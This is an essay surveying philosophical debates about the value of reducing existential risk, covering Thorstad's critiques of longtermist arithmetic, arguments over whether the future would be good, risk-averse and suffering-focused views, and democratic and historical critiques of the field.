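When the strength of a ground hasn't been stated, we can ask how strong it would need to be. Suppose that, purely for the sake of humanity's final value, people would give up a year of the world's income, roughly $100 trillion, to prevent certain extinction. If the strength of this reason is proportional to the reduction in risk, lowering the risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth $100 billion.

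The same calculation can be done with Greaves and MacAskill's figures for three kinds of protection. Spending $1 billion on AI safety lowers the risk by one in 100,000, which is worth $1 billion, so it just breaks even. The pandemic programme costs $250 billion and is worth about $45 million. Finding the remaining large asteroids costs up to $1.2 billion and is worth about $330. To justify the asteroid search on this ground alone, people would have to value humanity's survival at more than three million years of the world's income.

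Someone who believes in a strict duty not to endanger humanity can reject this way of reasoning, because she doesn't think the duty shrinks in proportion to the probability. But this duty falls mainly on people who create the danger. It could require a laboratory to stop engineering deadly viruses, however valuable the work was, while leaving astronomers with a much weaker duty to look for asteroids.

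## Whether survival has vast positive expected value (from 2018)

The utilitarian and longtermist arguments assume that humanity's future, if we survive, has an enormous positive expected value. They may overestimate this value, because the future could be much shorter or less populated than Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁶ lives implies. The value could also be negative, because future lives may contain suffering that their happiness does not make up for.

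### Surviving ten million centuries

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023; published in *Ethics* in 2024), Thorstad argues that longtermists have greatly overestimated the value of reducing existential risk. He grants the total view and, for simplicity, treats every existential catastrophe as extinction.

One of his examples is Bostrom's claim that cutting existential risk by 10⁻⁸ is worth 100 million lives. That figure assumes 10¹⁶ lives spread over a billion years, so humanity has to survive ten million centuries. If the risk of extinction is *r* in every century, the chance of surviving them all is (1 − *r*) to the power of ten million, which reaches 10⁻⁸ only if *r* is below about two in a million. Many longtermists put this century's risk at 15% to 20%, roughly 100,000 times higher. If the risk recurs, achieving Bostrom's cut therefore means keeping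 every century for a billion years about that much safer than this one.

We may be able to make the next century or two safer, but later generations will decide how much risk to run, and we can't monitor or punish them. If our generation runs a one-in-ten risk, about 100,000 later generations would have to run no risk at all to bring the average down to a target of one in a million per century.

Thorstad calls Bostrom's claim misleading rather than false, which seems fair. The arithmetic is correct if nearly all the danger lies in the near future, so that surviving it almost guarantees the billion years. But the arithmetic doesn't support that assumption, which is a forecast about later centuries.

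### Saved from one danger, exposed to the rest

Thorstad also objects that longtermists often value the removal of one risk as if there were no others. Millett and Snyder-Beattie, two biosecurity researchers, estimated in 2017 what a $250 billion programme would achieve if it lowered the risk from biological catastrophes by 1%. They assumed that Earth would otherwise have a population of ten billion for a million years. The programme looked like good value under all three of their methods for estimating biological risk, since many governments pay tens of thousands of dollars to save a year of life.

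Thorstad makes two changes. He includes the risk of extinction from all causes, because people saved from a virus may soon die in another catastrophe. He also assumes that the programme lowers biological risk only in this century, whereas Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed it would do so in every century. The table shows the cost of each year of life saved.

| Biological catastrophes expected per century | Original estimate | Total risk 20%, benefit in every century | Total risk 20%, benefit in this century only | Total risk 1%, benefit in this century only |
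|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 to 0.02 | $0.13 to $5 | $50 to $200 | $250 to $1,000 | $13 to $50 |
| 0.00005 to 0.00014 | $18 to $50 | $7,100 to $20,000 | $35,000 to $100,000 | $1,800 to $5,000 |
| 0.0000016 to 0.00008 | $31 to $1,600 | $12,500 to $625,000 | $60,000 to $3.1 million | $3,000 to $150,000 |

The best global health charities save a year of life for about $100. With both changes and a total risk of 20%, the biosecurity programme does worse than that on every estimate. With a total risk of 1%, it does better only if biological catastrophes are as likely as the top row's estimate.

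### The value of one safer century

Thorstad develops a general result from the same reasoning in another paper, *High Risk, Low Reward*. In a *Summary* of that paper, Riley Harris presents it as a challenge to the view that making extinction slightly less likely is by far the best use of our resources.

Suppose that each century humanity survives is worth *v*, and that the risk of extinction is *r* in every century. Humanity survives the first century with probability 1 − *r*, the first two with probability (1 − *r*)², and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

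*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

Suppose we remove a fraction *f* of this century's risk and leave the risk in later centuries unchanged. This raises the chance of surviving the century by *fr*. If we survive, we get this century's *v* plus a future that is again worth *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*, for a total of *v*/*r*. The expected gain is therefore *fr* × *v*/*r*, or *fv*.

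At *r* = 20%, the whole future is worth 4*v*. Removing all of this century's existential risk raises that to 5*v*, a gain equal to the value of one century.

| Risk per century | Value of the future | Gain from removing all of this century's risk | Gain from cutting it by 0.1 percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4*v* | *v* | 0.005*v* |
| 1% | 99*v* | *v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.1% | 999*v* | *v* | *v* |

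The last column shows what Thorstad calls a dialectical flip. People who want to convince others that existential risk matters usually argue that the risk is high. But if it is high in every century, a cut of a given size is worth less, because something else will probably kill us soon anyway. With ten billion lives per century and a 20% risk in each, a cut of 0.1 percentage points is worth 50 million lives, compared with 10 trillion on Bostrom's assumption of a billion safe years.

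Fifty million lives is still a great many, and the correction does not always change which cause comes first. Greaves and MacAskill assumed that spending $1 billion on AI safety would lower the risk of catastrophe by one in 100,000. At a constant risk of 20%, surviving this century is worth 50 billion lives, so the money would save an expected 500,000 people at $2,000 each. This is half the cost of saving a life with bednets, but far more than the $1 per life on their restricted estimate. Their pandemic programme would cost about $11 million per life. AI safety could therefore still rank first, but only if their assumption about what $1 billion achieves is roughly right, and its lead would be so small that an ordinary error could reverse it.

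The result also depends on each century being worth the same. If civilisation expands through space, later centuries could be worth far more. Suppose value grows with the cube of time, so that the second century is worth 8*v*, the third 27*v*, and so on. Removing this century's risk is then worth about 600*v* if the constant risk is 20%, and about 6 million *v* if it is 1%. So rapid growth can make removing this century's risk astronomically valuable again if risk is moderate, but it does much less at the higher levels of risk that many longtermists believe in.

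*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, points out that economists use a similar device. They discount future benefits at an annual rate because everyone might be dead by then. The Stern Review on climate change used 0.1% a year, which is about 9.5% a century and would make the whole future worth about 9.5*v*. A constant rate is a harmless simplification for a climate policy whose benefits arrive over two centuries, but over a million years the estimated value of the future depends almost entirely on whether the rate stays constant.

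### How many people there will be

Thorstad's remaining correction concerns population. Bostrom and others estimate how many people a planet or galaxy could support, but demographers forecast how many people there are likely to be, and their forecasts are much lower. Women worldwide now have about 2.3 children on average, down from more than 5 in 1965, and a population eventually shrinks if this figure stays below about 2. It is already 1.8 in the United States and 1.1 in South Korea. Most demographers expect the world's population to peak by 2100 at no more than 11 or 12 billion and then decline.

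Michael Geruso and Dean Spears calculate that if fertility settles permanently at 1.66 children per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, even without a catastrophe. At 1.8, the total is about 30 billion. Given 30 billion future people, Greaves and MacAskill's $1 billion for AI safety would save about 300,000 of them at $3,300 each, close to the cost of saving a life with bednets.

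A shrinking population also makes smaller catastrophes more important relative to extinction. *Is extinction risk mitigation uniquely cost-effective?* considers policymakers who care only about people now alive and divide their budget so that the last dollar spent on each danger saves the same expected number of present lives. If a war killed a quarter of the population and numbers never recovered, a quarter of all future people would be lost too, so a longtermist would also find the last dollar equally useful against war and against extinction. If numbers recovered within a few generations, the war would have very little effect on the long-run future, and the longtermist should move money to preventing extinction. Parfit's claim that the last 1% of deaths matters most likewise depends on the survivors rebuilding, and falling fertility gives a new reason to doubt that they would.

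Some people expect religious or other groups with large families to reverse the decline in fertility. Thorstad replies that fertility is falling quickly in those groups too, that children often do not adopt their parents' views about family size, and that such groups would need centuries to become a large share of the population. Others hope technology will make raising children easier, but washing machines, disposable nappies and shorter working hours have not stopped the decline.

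These are good reasons to reject the assumption that people will fill every place they could live, but weaker evidence that only 30 billion more people will be born. Demographers cannot know what people will want in the year 3000, and a society that saw itself dying out might change its policies drastically. Digital minds also complicate the forecast because they could copy themselves and someone might program them to value expansion. As Thorstad notes, a person who wants the largest possible happy population may then have to put the safety of digital minds before that of humans.

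Even if people settle space, they might do so slowly. Tarsney compares $1 million spent on humanity's survival with $1 million of health spending that provides 10,000 years of healthy life. If settlers spread at a tenth of the speed of light, the survival spending has the higher expected value when extinction risk is below about 1.3% a century. Thorstad instead supposes that settlers take 1,000 years to develop each planet before moving on to another star five light years away. The risk then has to be below about 0.15% a century for the survival spending to have the higher expected value.

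### A time of perils

The expected values become vast again if existential risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there, a hypothesis known as the time of perils. Suppose that the risk is 20% this century and one in a million in every later century. If humanity survives this century, it can then expect about a million more, so removing all of this century's risk is worth about 200,000*v* instead of *v*.

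This figure falls quickly if the danger lasts. If the risk stays at 20% for ten centuries before it drops, removing this century's risk is worth about 27,000*v*. If it stays there for fifty centuries, the gain is less than 5*v*, because we would almost certainly die out before reaching safety. A large gain also requires the later risk to be extremely low. Even if the risk fell from 20% to 0.1% after this century, the gain would be only about 200*v*.

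Risk could fall this way for several reasons. A single asteroid or virus could not kill everyone if people lived around many stars. A superintelligence that shared our values might detect dangerous projects in time to stop them. Richer and more experienced societies might also take more care. But distance gives less protection against a hostile AI that can travel, and a technology powerful enough to end all other dangers could itself be the greatest danger. It is also unclear why risk would stay low for a million centuries without exception.

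To claim the 200,000*v*, a defender of the hypothesis must also show that present efforts make humanity more likely to reach the safe period, rather than merely delaying a catastrophe. If a treaty stops a laboratory from releasing a virus this century but the same virus escapes just before the safe period begins, the treaty has only given humanity some extra time.

### Is a small credence enough?

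The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell replies that the time of perils does not have to be probable for the stakes to be high. If we give 99% credence to a constant risk, which makes removing this century's risk worth *v*, and 1% to a time of perils, which makes it worth 200,000*v*, the average is about 2,000*v*, nearly all of it from the unlikely hypothesis. He therefore thinks that showing the arguments for a time of perils to be inconclusive does not show that the stakes are low. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog applies the same reasoning to population. If Bostrom's estimate of 10⁵² happy people has a 0.01% chance of being right, the expected number if we avoid extinction is still 10⁴⁸.

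In *Epistemics (Part 10)* (December 2025), Thorstad called this move "the nontrivial probability gambit". He objects that it assigns probabilities of 1% or 0.01% without evidence. Anyone can invent a future with enormous stakes, such as his "time of carols", in which somebody ties up everyone who will ever live and forces them to listen to Christmas carols. He would readily give this a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. He argues that most of the countless detailed stories about the distant future must have tiny probabilities because they exclude one another.

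The versions of the time of perils hypothesis that imply vast value combine four claims: risk is now around 10% to 20% a century, it will fall within a few centuries, it will fall by a factor of perhaps 10,000 to 100,000, and it will stay low for a million years or more. Thorstad doubts that this combination deserves a probability anywhere near 1%. He adds that longtermists make the same move about fanaticism and rival moral theories, and that each use removes some orders of magnitude from their estimate. Many modest objections might therefore together defeat a case that none of them defeats alone, a strategy he calls "shedding zeroes".

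Yetter-Chappell answered that he had been explaining how expected value works, not arguing for a particular probability, and that he finds the time of carols far less credible than the time of perils. His point about expected value is sound, so the dispute is about how probable the time of perils is. In the example, the time of perils adds less than *v* only if its probability is below one in 200,000. If each of the four claims has a 10% chance given the ones before it, their combined probability is one in 10,000 and the time of perils adds 20*v*, but at 1% each it adds almost nothing.

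The higher end of that range seems more reasonable. Thorstad's challenge already assumes that risk is high now, so he can't also count that claim as a further implausible assumption. There is reason to expect the risk to fall, because people want to survive and will work to reduce it, whereas nobody is working towards a time of carols. But 20*v* is very different from 200,000*v*. The credence also has to be in risk falling. Uncertainty about how high a constant risk is does not raise the expected value, because removing a fraction *f* of it is worth *fv* at every level.

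Thorstad also infers from the three mistakes that if careful authors overlooked factors that change the answer by several orders of magnitude, there are probably others nobody has noticed yet. This is a reason to distrust his corrected figures as well.

### Whether the future would be good

If an average future century would contain more bad than good, *v* is negative, and a long, safe future would be much worse than a short one. Brauner and Grosse-Holz gave the most detailed defence of the usual assumption that *v* is positive in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* (2018). They take a broadly total view and focus on futures in which humans or their descendants settle space, since those would contain most future beings.

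Brauner and Grosse-Holz begin by imagining that civilisation spreads much as it is now. Most people seem to find their lives worth living, but most farmed animals live on factory farms in conditions that probably make their lives bad overall. For every human there are also between 100 million and 10 billion insects and spiders, most of which die young. When the model weights each animal by its number of neurons, total welfare is positive. When it uses the square root of that number, which gives small animals more weight, the total is negative. They conclude that extrapolating from the present does not settle the question.

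Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue mainly from what future agents will want. Those agents might value what we would value after careful reflection, or things we consider neutral, such as enormous monuments, but are very unlikely to value exactly what we consider bad. They conclude that powerful agents would create happiness on purpose much more often than suffering. If such agents spent 10% of their resources on making happy minds, 1% on making miserable ones and the rest on neutral things, the future would be good unless a unit of resources spent on miserable minds produced at least ten times as much suffering as a unit spent on happy minds produced happiness.

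This argument covers what agents do on purpose, but much of the suffering humans cause is a side effect. Factory farms hurt chickens, but people built them to get cheap meat. Future agents might create vast numbers of digital minds to do their work, without caring or even knowing whether those minds suffer. Brauner and Grosse-Holz acknowledge this danger. They think the happiness created deliberately could plausibly outweigh such suffering, and that even a little concern for these workers could do a great deal of good. But they call the overall value very uncertain.

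They put more trust in two other considerations. Human extinction might not leave the universe empty, since another species, aliens or an AI that had escaped human control could settle space instead, and probably with values further from ours. Many efforts to prevent extinction also prevent smaller catastrophes and promote peace. They estimate roughly that the long-term benefit of preventing smaller catastrophes is about half that of preventing extinction. (They also discuss the value of letting wiser descendants decide whether to settle space, but think it fairly small.)

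The second consideration supports treaties and disease surveillance better than it supports survival itself. If most of the benefit comes from peace and cooperation, someone could pursue those directly and remain neutral about extinction. The first consideration is strongest when the threat is AI, because an AI that killed everyone might then create many suffering minds of its own. It doesn't apply if the alternative to survival is a dead planet that no one ever visits.

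### The price of a good future

A longtermist critic of Brauner and Grosse-Holz accepted that the future could contain far more happiness than misery, but denied that this would make it good. The total view, which adds up happiness and suffering on a single scale, leads to the Very Repugnant Conclusion: for any world in which everybody is blissfully happy, there is a better world with a larger number of people in constant agony, provided it also has enough people whose lives are barely worth living. The critic thought that a vast future might be a milder version of this second world, with happy or neutral lives for most people and torment for a minority that is still astronomically large.

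The critic also doubted that moral progress would prevent this. A person in 1921 who expected humans to cause less suffering as their morals improved would not have foreseen industrial animal farming. We may find it even harder to sympathise with artificial minds than with chickens. Happiness may also require many conditions to hold together, so that the failure of any one is enough to cause misery.

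Anthis (2022), in *The Future Might Not Be So Great*, listed arguments on both sides and scored each by its weight. The positive arguments include the decline of violence and poverty and the tendency of agents to benefit from cooperating. The negative arguments include humanity's treatment of animals and the possibility that someone would create suffering minds as a threat, for instance by torturing simulated copies of a rival until the rival handed over resources. Anthis also expects that many of the beings capable of suffering may be powerless to leave or protect themselves.

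When he combined the scores in different ways, about 30% of the totals were highly negative, 40% weakly negative and 30% weakly positive. Almost none were highly positive. These percentages are shares of the ways he added up his own scores, not probabilities that the future will be bad, and he warns that several of the arguments overlap. He concludes only that the expected value is not highly positive, and he would move some resources from preventing extinction to improving the lives of future beings.

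That is enough to threaten the dominance claim. If good and bad futures almost cancelled out, so that the average future was worth one millionth of the best, 10¹⁶ lives would be worth only as much as 10¹⁰ good ones. Making the future slightly better could then do much more good than slightly raising the chance of survival.

### A utilitarian who dislikes risk

The arguments so far assume that we should maximise expected value. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, grants the longtermist's consequentialism and theory of value but denies that we must maximise expected value. He argues that we should use a decision theory that lets us give worse outcomes more weight. In risk-weighted expected utility, the best-known theory of this kind, one ranks the outcomes from worst to best, starts with the value of the worst, and adds each improvement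 on it, multiplied by a weight:

*u*₁ + *R*(*p*₂)(*u*₂ − *u*₁) + *R*(*p*₃)(*u*₃ − *u*₂) + …

- *u*₁ is the value of the worst outcome, *u*₂ the value of the next worst, and so on.
- *p*₂ is the probability of getting at least *u*₂, and *p*₃ the probability of getting at least *u*₃.
- *R* is a function that expresses one's attitude to risk. If *R*(*p*) = *p*, the sum is ordinary expected value. A risk-averse person might use *R*(*p*) = *p*², which turns a 10% chance of an improvement into a weight of only 1%.

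Suppose that humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century. If it survives, there is a 10% chance of a vast happy future worth 1,000, a 1% chance of a vast miserable one worth −1,000, and otherwise a future worth 0. Extinction is also worth 0. This gives an 8% chance of the happy future, a 0.8% chance of the miserable one and a 91.2% chance of an outcome worth 0. The expected value is 80 − 8 = 72, so an ordinary utilitarian wants humanity to survive.

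With *R*(*p*) = *p*², the total is −1,000 + (0.992² × 1,000) + (0.08² × 1,000), or about −9.5, which is worse than the 0 for certain extinction. Raising the chance of survival from 80% to 81% increases the expected value to 72.9 but lowers the risk-weighted value slightly, from −9.54 to −9.57. The happy future is ten times as likely as the miserable one, but squaring cuts its weight from 8% to 0.64% and roughly doubles the weight of the miserable one.

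In the published version, Pettigrew concludes that if the consequentialism behind longtermism is correct, risk-averse theories do not always favour longtermist projects and sometimes favour hastening human extinction. A reader who finds this monstrous can reject the decision rule or the assumption that only the value of outcomes matters.

A defender of risk aversion has to explain why it belongs in ethics. The philosopher Lara Buchak thinks that when we choose for other people, we should be cautious by default, out of respect for the attitudes to risk they might have. *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* objects that nobody knows how to extend this idea to choices that affect how many people will exist. *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction* (2024) adds that our choices will affect which attitudes future people have, so there are no fixed attitudes to respect.

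The second paper also makes the simpler objection that even a very risk-averse person might do better to reduce the dangers humanity will face if it survives than to hasten extinction. In the example, lowering the chance of survival from 80% to 79% improves the risk-weighted total by only 0.04. Halving the chance that survivors end up in misery improves it by about 8, and after that change the same rule favours preventing extinction. So the argument for hastening extinction requires both risk aversion and the premise that we can do little to prevent the worst futures.

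### Negative utilitarianism and antinatalism

Negative utilitarians do not need a special attitude to risk, because they believe that only reducing suffering matters. More moderate suffering-focused views give suffering extra weight, or hold that no amount of happiness can make up for the most extreme suffering. These views fit some common judgements. Most people think it terrible to create a child who will live in agony, but few think it terrible not to create a happy one. Many would refuse to endure an hour of the worst torture for any amount of later pleasure.

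The standard objection to negative utilitarianism, published by R. N. Smart in 1958, is that a ruler who could destroy humanity instantly and painlessly would have a duty to do so. On the strict version, this would be true even if everyone led a wonderful life apart from an occasional headache. Negative utilitarians can answer that real attempts would be neither painless nor certain to succeed, that survivors of a failed attempt might suffer for generations, and that wild animals would go on suffering after humans had gone. These are reasons not to try, but they are the wrong reasons, because killing billions of happy people would be wrong even if it worked perfectly. The total view has a similar problem with Bostrom's case of painless replacement.

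The moderate views avoid Smart's conclusion in a world of headaches, but those that treat extreme suffering as beyond compensation need a threshold for what counts as extreme. We can imagine a long series of pains from torture to a headache, each barely milder than the last. Somewhere in the series, one pain must be too bad for any amount of happiness to outweigh, while the next, which feels almost the same, is not. If suffering is instead given ten times the weight of happiness, there is no such threshold, but enough happiness can outweigh torture.

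People who hold these views need not oppose work on existential risk. Brauner and Grosse-Holz considered the moral outlook least favourable to their conclusion, which combines a strong focus on suffering, unusual values and little expectation of learning anything new. They judged that, on this outlook, most targeted work against extinction is roughly neutral, but work to prevent a takeover by misaligned AI is probably good. Their critic, though much more sympathetic to suffering-focused ethics, also argued against trying to increase the risk of extinction, because doing so would be uncooperative towards people with other values and might cause catastrophes that leave survivors worse off.

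Antinatalists reach a similar conclusion about the future from an argument about birth. In *Better Never to Have Been* (2006), the philosopher David Benatar argued that coming into existence is always a harm. In his view, the pains in a life are bad and its pleasures good, but if the person never exists, the absence of pain is good even though nobody enjoys it, while the absence of pleasure is not bad, because nobody misses it. He concludes that never existing has an advantage and no real disadvantage. Benatar also thinks people overestimate how good their lives are, because they adapt to hardship and remember pleasant events more easily.

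Benatar's argument implies that a single pinprick in an otherwise perfect life would make it better never to have been born. Critics also ask why the absence of pain should count as good when it benefits nobody, if the absence of pleasure doesn't count as bad when it deprives nobody. Benatar replies that this asymmetry explains why we have a duty not to create miserable people but no duty to create happy ones. A simpler explanation is that a miserable person we create has a complaint against us, whereas a happy person we never create does not, and this doesn't imply that creating a happy person harms her.

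Benatar distinguishes lives worth starting from lives worth continuing. People who already exist usually have a strong interest in not dying, so his argument does not support killing anyone. An antinatalist therefore has excellent reasons to prevent a nuclear war. Benatar favours extinction through people choosing not to have children. Even then, the last generation would grow old with nobody to grow food or care for them, so he has to weigh their suffering against that of the people who would otherwise be born.

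## Objections to resting the priority on one ethical outlook (from 2021)

A government that spends public money on existential risk has to justify it to citizens who may not be transhumanists, utilitarians or longtermists. Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, argued that the field of existential risk research could not do this. They were criticising their own field, as Cremer worked at a research centre devoted to the subject in Oxford and Kemp at one in Cambridge. They repeated the argument in a revised book chapter, also titled *Democratising Risk* (2024).

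### The techno-utopian approach

Cremer and Kemp criticise what they call the techno-utopian approach, a combination of views based on transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism. Together these imply that a technologically mature future could contain enormous value, that failing to achieve it would be an existential catastrophe, and that we have an overwhelming duty to prevent that failure. An author can take this approach without accepting every part of it, just as countries with very different economies can all be capitalist.

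Cremer and Kemp do not claim that the pillars are false, and in a forum post also headed *Democratising Risk*, Cremer wrote that they agreed with some parts of each. They object that very few people accept all three, and that a field concerned with everyone's survival shouldn't depend on them. In a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association, 90% of the 760 respondents were men, and the median age was in the early thirties. Cremer and Kemp also object that the original definition of existential risk includes permanent stagnation and so treats a billion years of fair, sustainable life as morally equivalent to a nuclear war that kills everyone. The claim of equivalence goes too far, because two outcomes can belong to one category without being equally bad, but most people would probably be surprised to find these two in the same category.

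Cremer and Kemp argue that more abstract definitions only seem to avoid the problem. Ord's phrase "humanity's longterm potential" doesn't mention posthumans or technology, but they think the values return when someone applies it. Ord counts a permanent return to life without agriculture as an unrecovered collapse, and they see no reason why a person who cares most about virtue, freedom or equality should agree. One reader replied that nearly half of all children would probably die in such a future, which people with those values would also want to avoid. This is a good reply about the example, but it appeals to a value, the survival of children, and so supports Cremer and Kemp's general point. They prefer Bostrom's openly transhumanist definition in one respect, because readers can see what they are being asked to accept.

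Hidden values can also affect policy. *The Precipice* ranks AI as the largest source of existential risk this century, but recommends research into making advanced AI safe over delaying or stopping its development. Cremer and Kemp think this makes sense only if the technology is inevitable or worth having despite the danger. Given the same estimate, a reader who is indifferent to a high-tech future might choose to stop AI development.

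### Ranking risks without values

Cremer and Kemp's remedy is to divide the subject into four areas. Extinction ethics asks whether and why human extinction would be bad. Existential ethics asks which forms of society are good or bad, now and in the distant future. The other two are mainly scientific, one studying what makes global catastrophes likely and the other what makes human extinction likely. Researchers could then estimate the chance that a virus kills everyone without first agreeing on what humanity should become.

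Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at one in six. Journalists have repeatedly reported this as the chance of extinction, but his figure also includes permanent tyranny and unrecovered collapse, so readers can't work out the probability of extinction from the total.

The separation works less well when people have to decide which danger to address first. Suppose an asteroid has a one in a million chance of killing all 8 billion people, and a pandemic has a one in a hundred chance of killing 10% of them. If we rank the dangers by their contribution to extinction, the asteroid comes first. If we rank them by expected deaths, the pandemic comes first, with 8 million expected deaths to the asteroid's 8,000. Both rankings use the same scientific estimates, so further research into asteroids or viruses could not settle which ranking to use.

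Even the choice of what to measure depends on values. Cremer and Kemp want the science to focus on *Homo sapiens*, partly because existing people can be consulted about their future. A transhumanist would object that this leaves out whether humans have descendants of another species. Cremer and Kemp accept that risk analysis will always be partly subjective, and their proposal is best understood as a way to keep the value judgements visible and open to dispute.

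### Dangerous responses and democratic checks

Cremer and Kemp also worry about response risk, the danger that an attempt to prevent a catastrophe will itself cause harm. Governments have often used emergencies to expand their powers. The United States passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the threat of sudden nuclear war led it to give the president sole power to launch nuclear weapons. If the emergency is human extinction, almost any measure can look proportionate. Cremer and Kemp compare the danger to Stalin's use of Marx, who never intended to justify a dictatorship.

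The main example in these objections is Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis" (2019), the idea that some future invention might by default destroy civilisation. Bostrom described a system in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, while officials watch the recordings and can send police or drones. He presented it as what safety might require if such an invention were possible, which is a weaker claim than recommending it now. But one of the policy implications he published was that in some scenarios the system would have to exist before the invention did, and an autocrat could quote that sentence without its conditions.

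The approach also makes it hard to refuse dangerous technology. If a permanent halt to technological progress is itself an existential catastrophe, humanity has to accept either the risks of new inventions or the surveillance meant to control them. Cremer and Kemp think that people who do not value technological maturity have a third option of banning the most dangerous inventions. They cite the 1976 convention against the military use of weather modification, which seems to have curtailed research on the subject. But bans would also need enforcement, and a small laboratory working on viruses is harder to detect than an attempt to change the monsoon.

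To control response risk, they want assemblies of ordinary citizens to debate proposed policies before anyone adopts them. They argue that voters will not tolerate policies likely to kill many of them, and that democracies prevent famines and are less likely to go to war. They cite work by Lu Hong and Scott Page showing that a diverse group of problem-solvers can be more accurate than a group whose members are individually better but think alike.

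Hong and Page's result applies to people who share a goal but search for it in different ways. It is a good argument for including more disciplines and backgrounds when estimating a risk, but it doesn't show that a diverse group will choose better goals. The historical examples are also mixed, since an elected legislature passed the Patriot Act. Cremer and Kemp can answer that the legislature acted during a few weeks of fear, without the careful deliberation they have in mind. A harder problem, which a reader raised in response to Cremer's post, is how to include future generations, who would bear many of the consequences but cannot vote or sit in an assembly.

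One could also argue that the field doesn't need to be representative, since cancer specialists don't resemble the general population and nobody thinks their findings are worse for it. This is a sound defence of research, but it is weaker when researchers advise governments on which risks to accept. A specialist who tells a patient the chances of surviving an operation does not usually decide whether the patient will have it. Cremer and Kemp note that the field's ideas have already reached a United Nations report and a British prime minister.

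### Objections to the field's origins and to its central concept

Other critics focus on where these ideas came from. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres use the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism (the expectation of superhuman machine intelligence), cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Their 2024 paper, which DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* summarises, is mainly about the race to build artificial general intelligence. In it, they argue that the values behind this goal have their roots in the Anglo-American eugenics movement, which tried to improve the human population by controlling who had children.

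According to *Whose Safety?* (2026), Gebru and Torres think the bundle inherited the eugenicists' ideas about IQ and that, like many religions, it promises either utopia or apocalypse. On this account, fear of an AI apocalypse encourages people to build the technology before someone less careful does. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) reports that some researchers in AI ethics think this history undermines the moral and intellectual legitimacy of research on aligning AI with human goals.

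In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, the journalist Ozy Brennan grants that the TESCREAL label can help outsiders see shared assumptions. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research and the investor Marc Andreessen wants to accelerate it, but both assume that AI will largely determine the future and that intelligent beings descended from humanity should spread across the stars. Brennan objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the seven views as if they held them all, when an effective altruist may fear advanced AI and have no interest in becoming posthuman. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) similarly warns that sceptics of artificial general intelligence, including Gebru and Torres, risk making their target look more uniform than it is. Brennan adds that much of the disagreement is about facts, since someone who expects AI to cause extinction within 30 years will worry about it more than someone who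 doesn't.

In *Calamity Theory* (2021), the literary scholars Joshua Schuster and Derek Woods criticise the concept of existential risk itself. In the first chapter, *Endgame Philosophy*, they argue that genocide concerns the whole species because its perpetrators try to permanently eliminate some ways of being human. They cite the Potawatomi scholar Kyle Whyte, who says that many Indigenous peoples have already lived through the collapse and displacement that others now dread. They also dispute Bostrom's evidence that human extinction is neglected. He had found far more papers on dung beetles than on human extinction. When Schuster and Woods repeated the search in 2020, they found 2,103 papers on dung beetles and 100 on human extinction, but also 7,166 on genocide.

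Broadening the term to include genocide wouldn't show that extinction matters less, and we would then need another word for events from which nobody recovers. But Schuster and Woods are right that the death of a people can be a permanent loss even if the species survives. Anyone who accepts Frick's view that humanity is valuable for its own sake, as cultures and works of art are, has a reason to agree. Their positive proposal is less definite. CAPAS's *Anti-Apocalyptic Methods for Apocalypse Studies*, a summary by one of the book's authors, recommends consultation, consent and shared burdens over technological rescue, but this offers little guidance on how much to spend on detecting asteroids.

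### What origins and funding can show

Neither an argument's history nor a billionaire's funding can make it invalid. Parfit's comparison between killing 99% of people and killing everyone would be no weaker if a eugenicist had thought of it first, because readers can check each step for themselves.

The origins of a claim matter more when readers have to take it on trust. Nobody can check Greaves and MacAskill's assumption that $1 billion would prevent 1% of AI catastrophes, so it is reasonable to ask who finds it plausible and why. The history of eugenics is also a reason to re-examine particular claims about intelligence. Bostrom's 2002 list of existential risks included "dysgenic pressures", the possibility that civilisation would suffer if its more gifted members had fewer children, though he thought other developments would make this irrelevant long before it had any effect. A reader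 can reject that item and still hold the same view of the risk from nuclear war.

Funding can also affect which arguments people hear. Suppose ten researchers reach conclusions their funders like and ten reach conclusions their funders dislike, but six of the second group keep quiet. The literature then contains ten papers on one side and four on the other, although the researchers are evenly divided. The ten papers are no worse for this, but their number is poor evidence of a consensus.

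In the forum post *Democratising Risk*, Cremer described pressure of this kind, saying that senior scholars had tried to stop the paper's publication, largely for fear of offending funders. Several grantmakers replied publicly that they would not hold the paper against its authors, and some offered to fund more criticism. Even if the fear was mistaken, it could have kept other critics quiet.

### What people think about extinction

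Whether the outlook is unrepresentative is partly an empirical question. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested Parfit's prediction that most people would not share his view of extinction. They asked participants to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills 100%. Participants who ranked them in that order then said which difference in badness was greater, that between no catastrophe and 80% or that between 80% and 100%. Those who chose the second counted as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

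Other participants saw altered versions. In one, the victims were zebras, and in another, the catastrophe sterilised people without killing them. In a third, participants were reminded that humanity could recover from the loss of 80% and go on to a long future. In a "utopia" version, survivors would recover and humanity would then live for a very long time in a world better than today's in every conceivable way.

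The samples were 1,251 British adults, 855 American adults, 196 Oxford students and 71 people who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause. The table gives the share who found extinction uniquely bad, among those who ranked the outcomes in the expected order.

| Version | British adults | American adults | Oxford students | People focused on existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
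| Standard | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Reminder of the long-term future | 50% | 39% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

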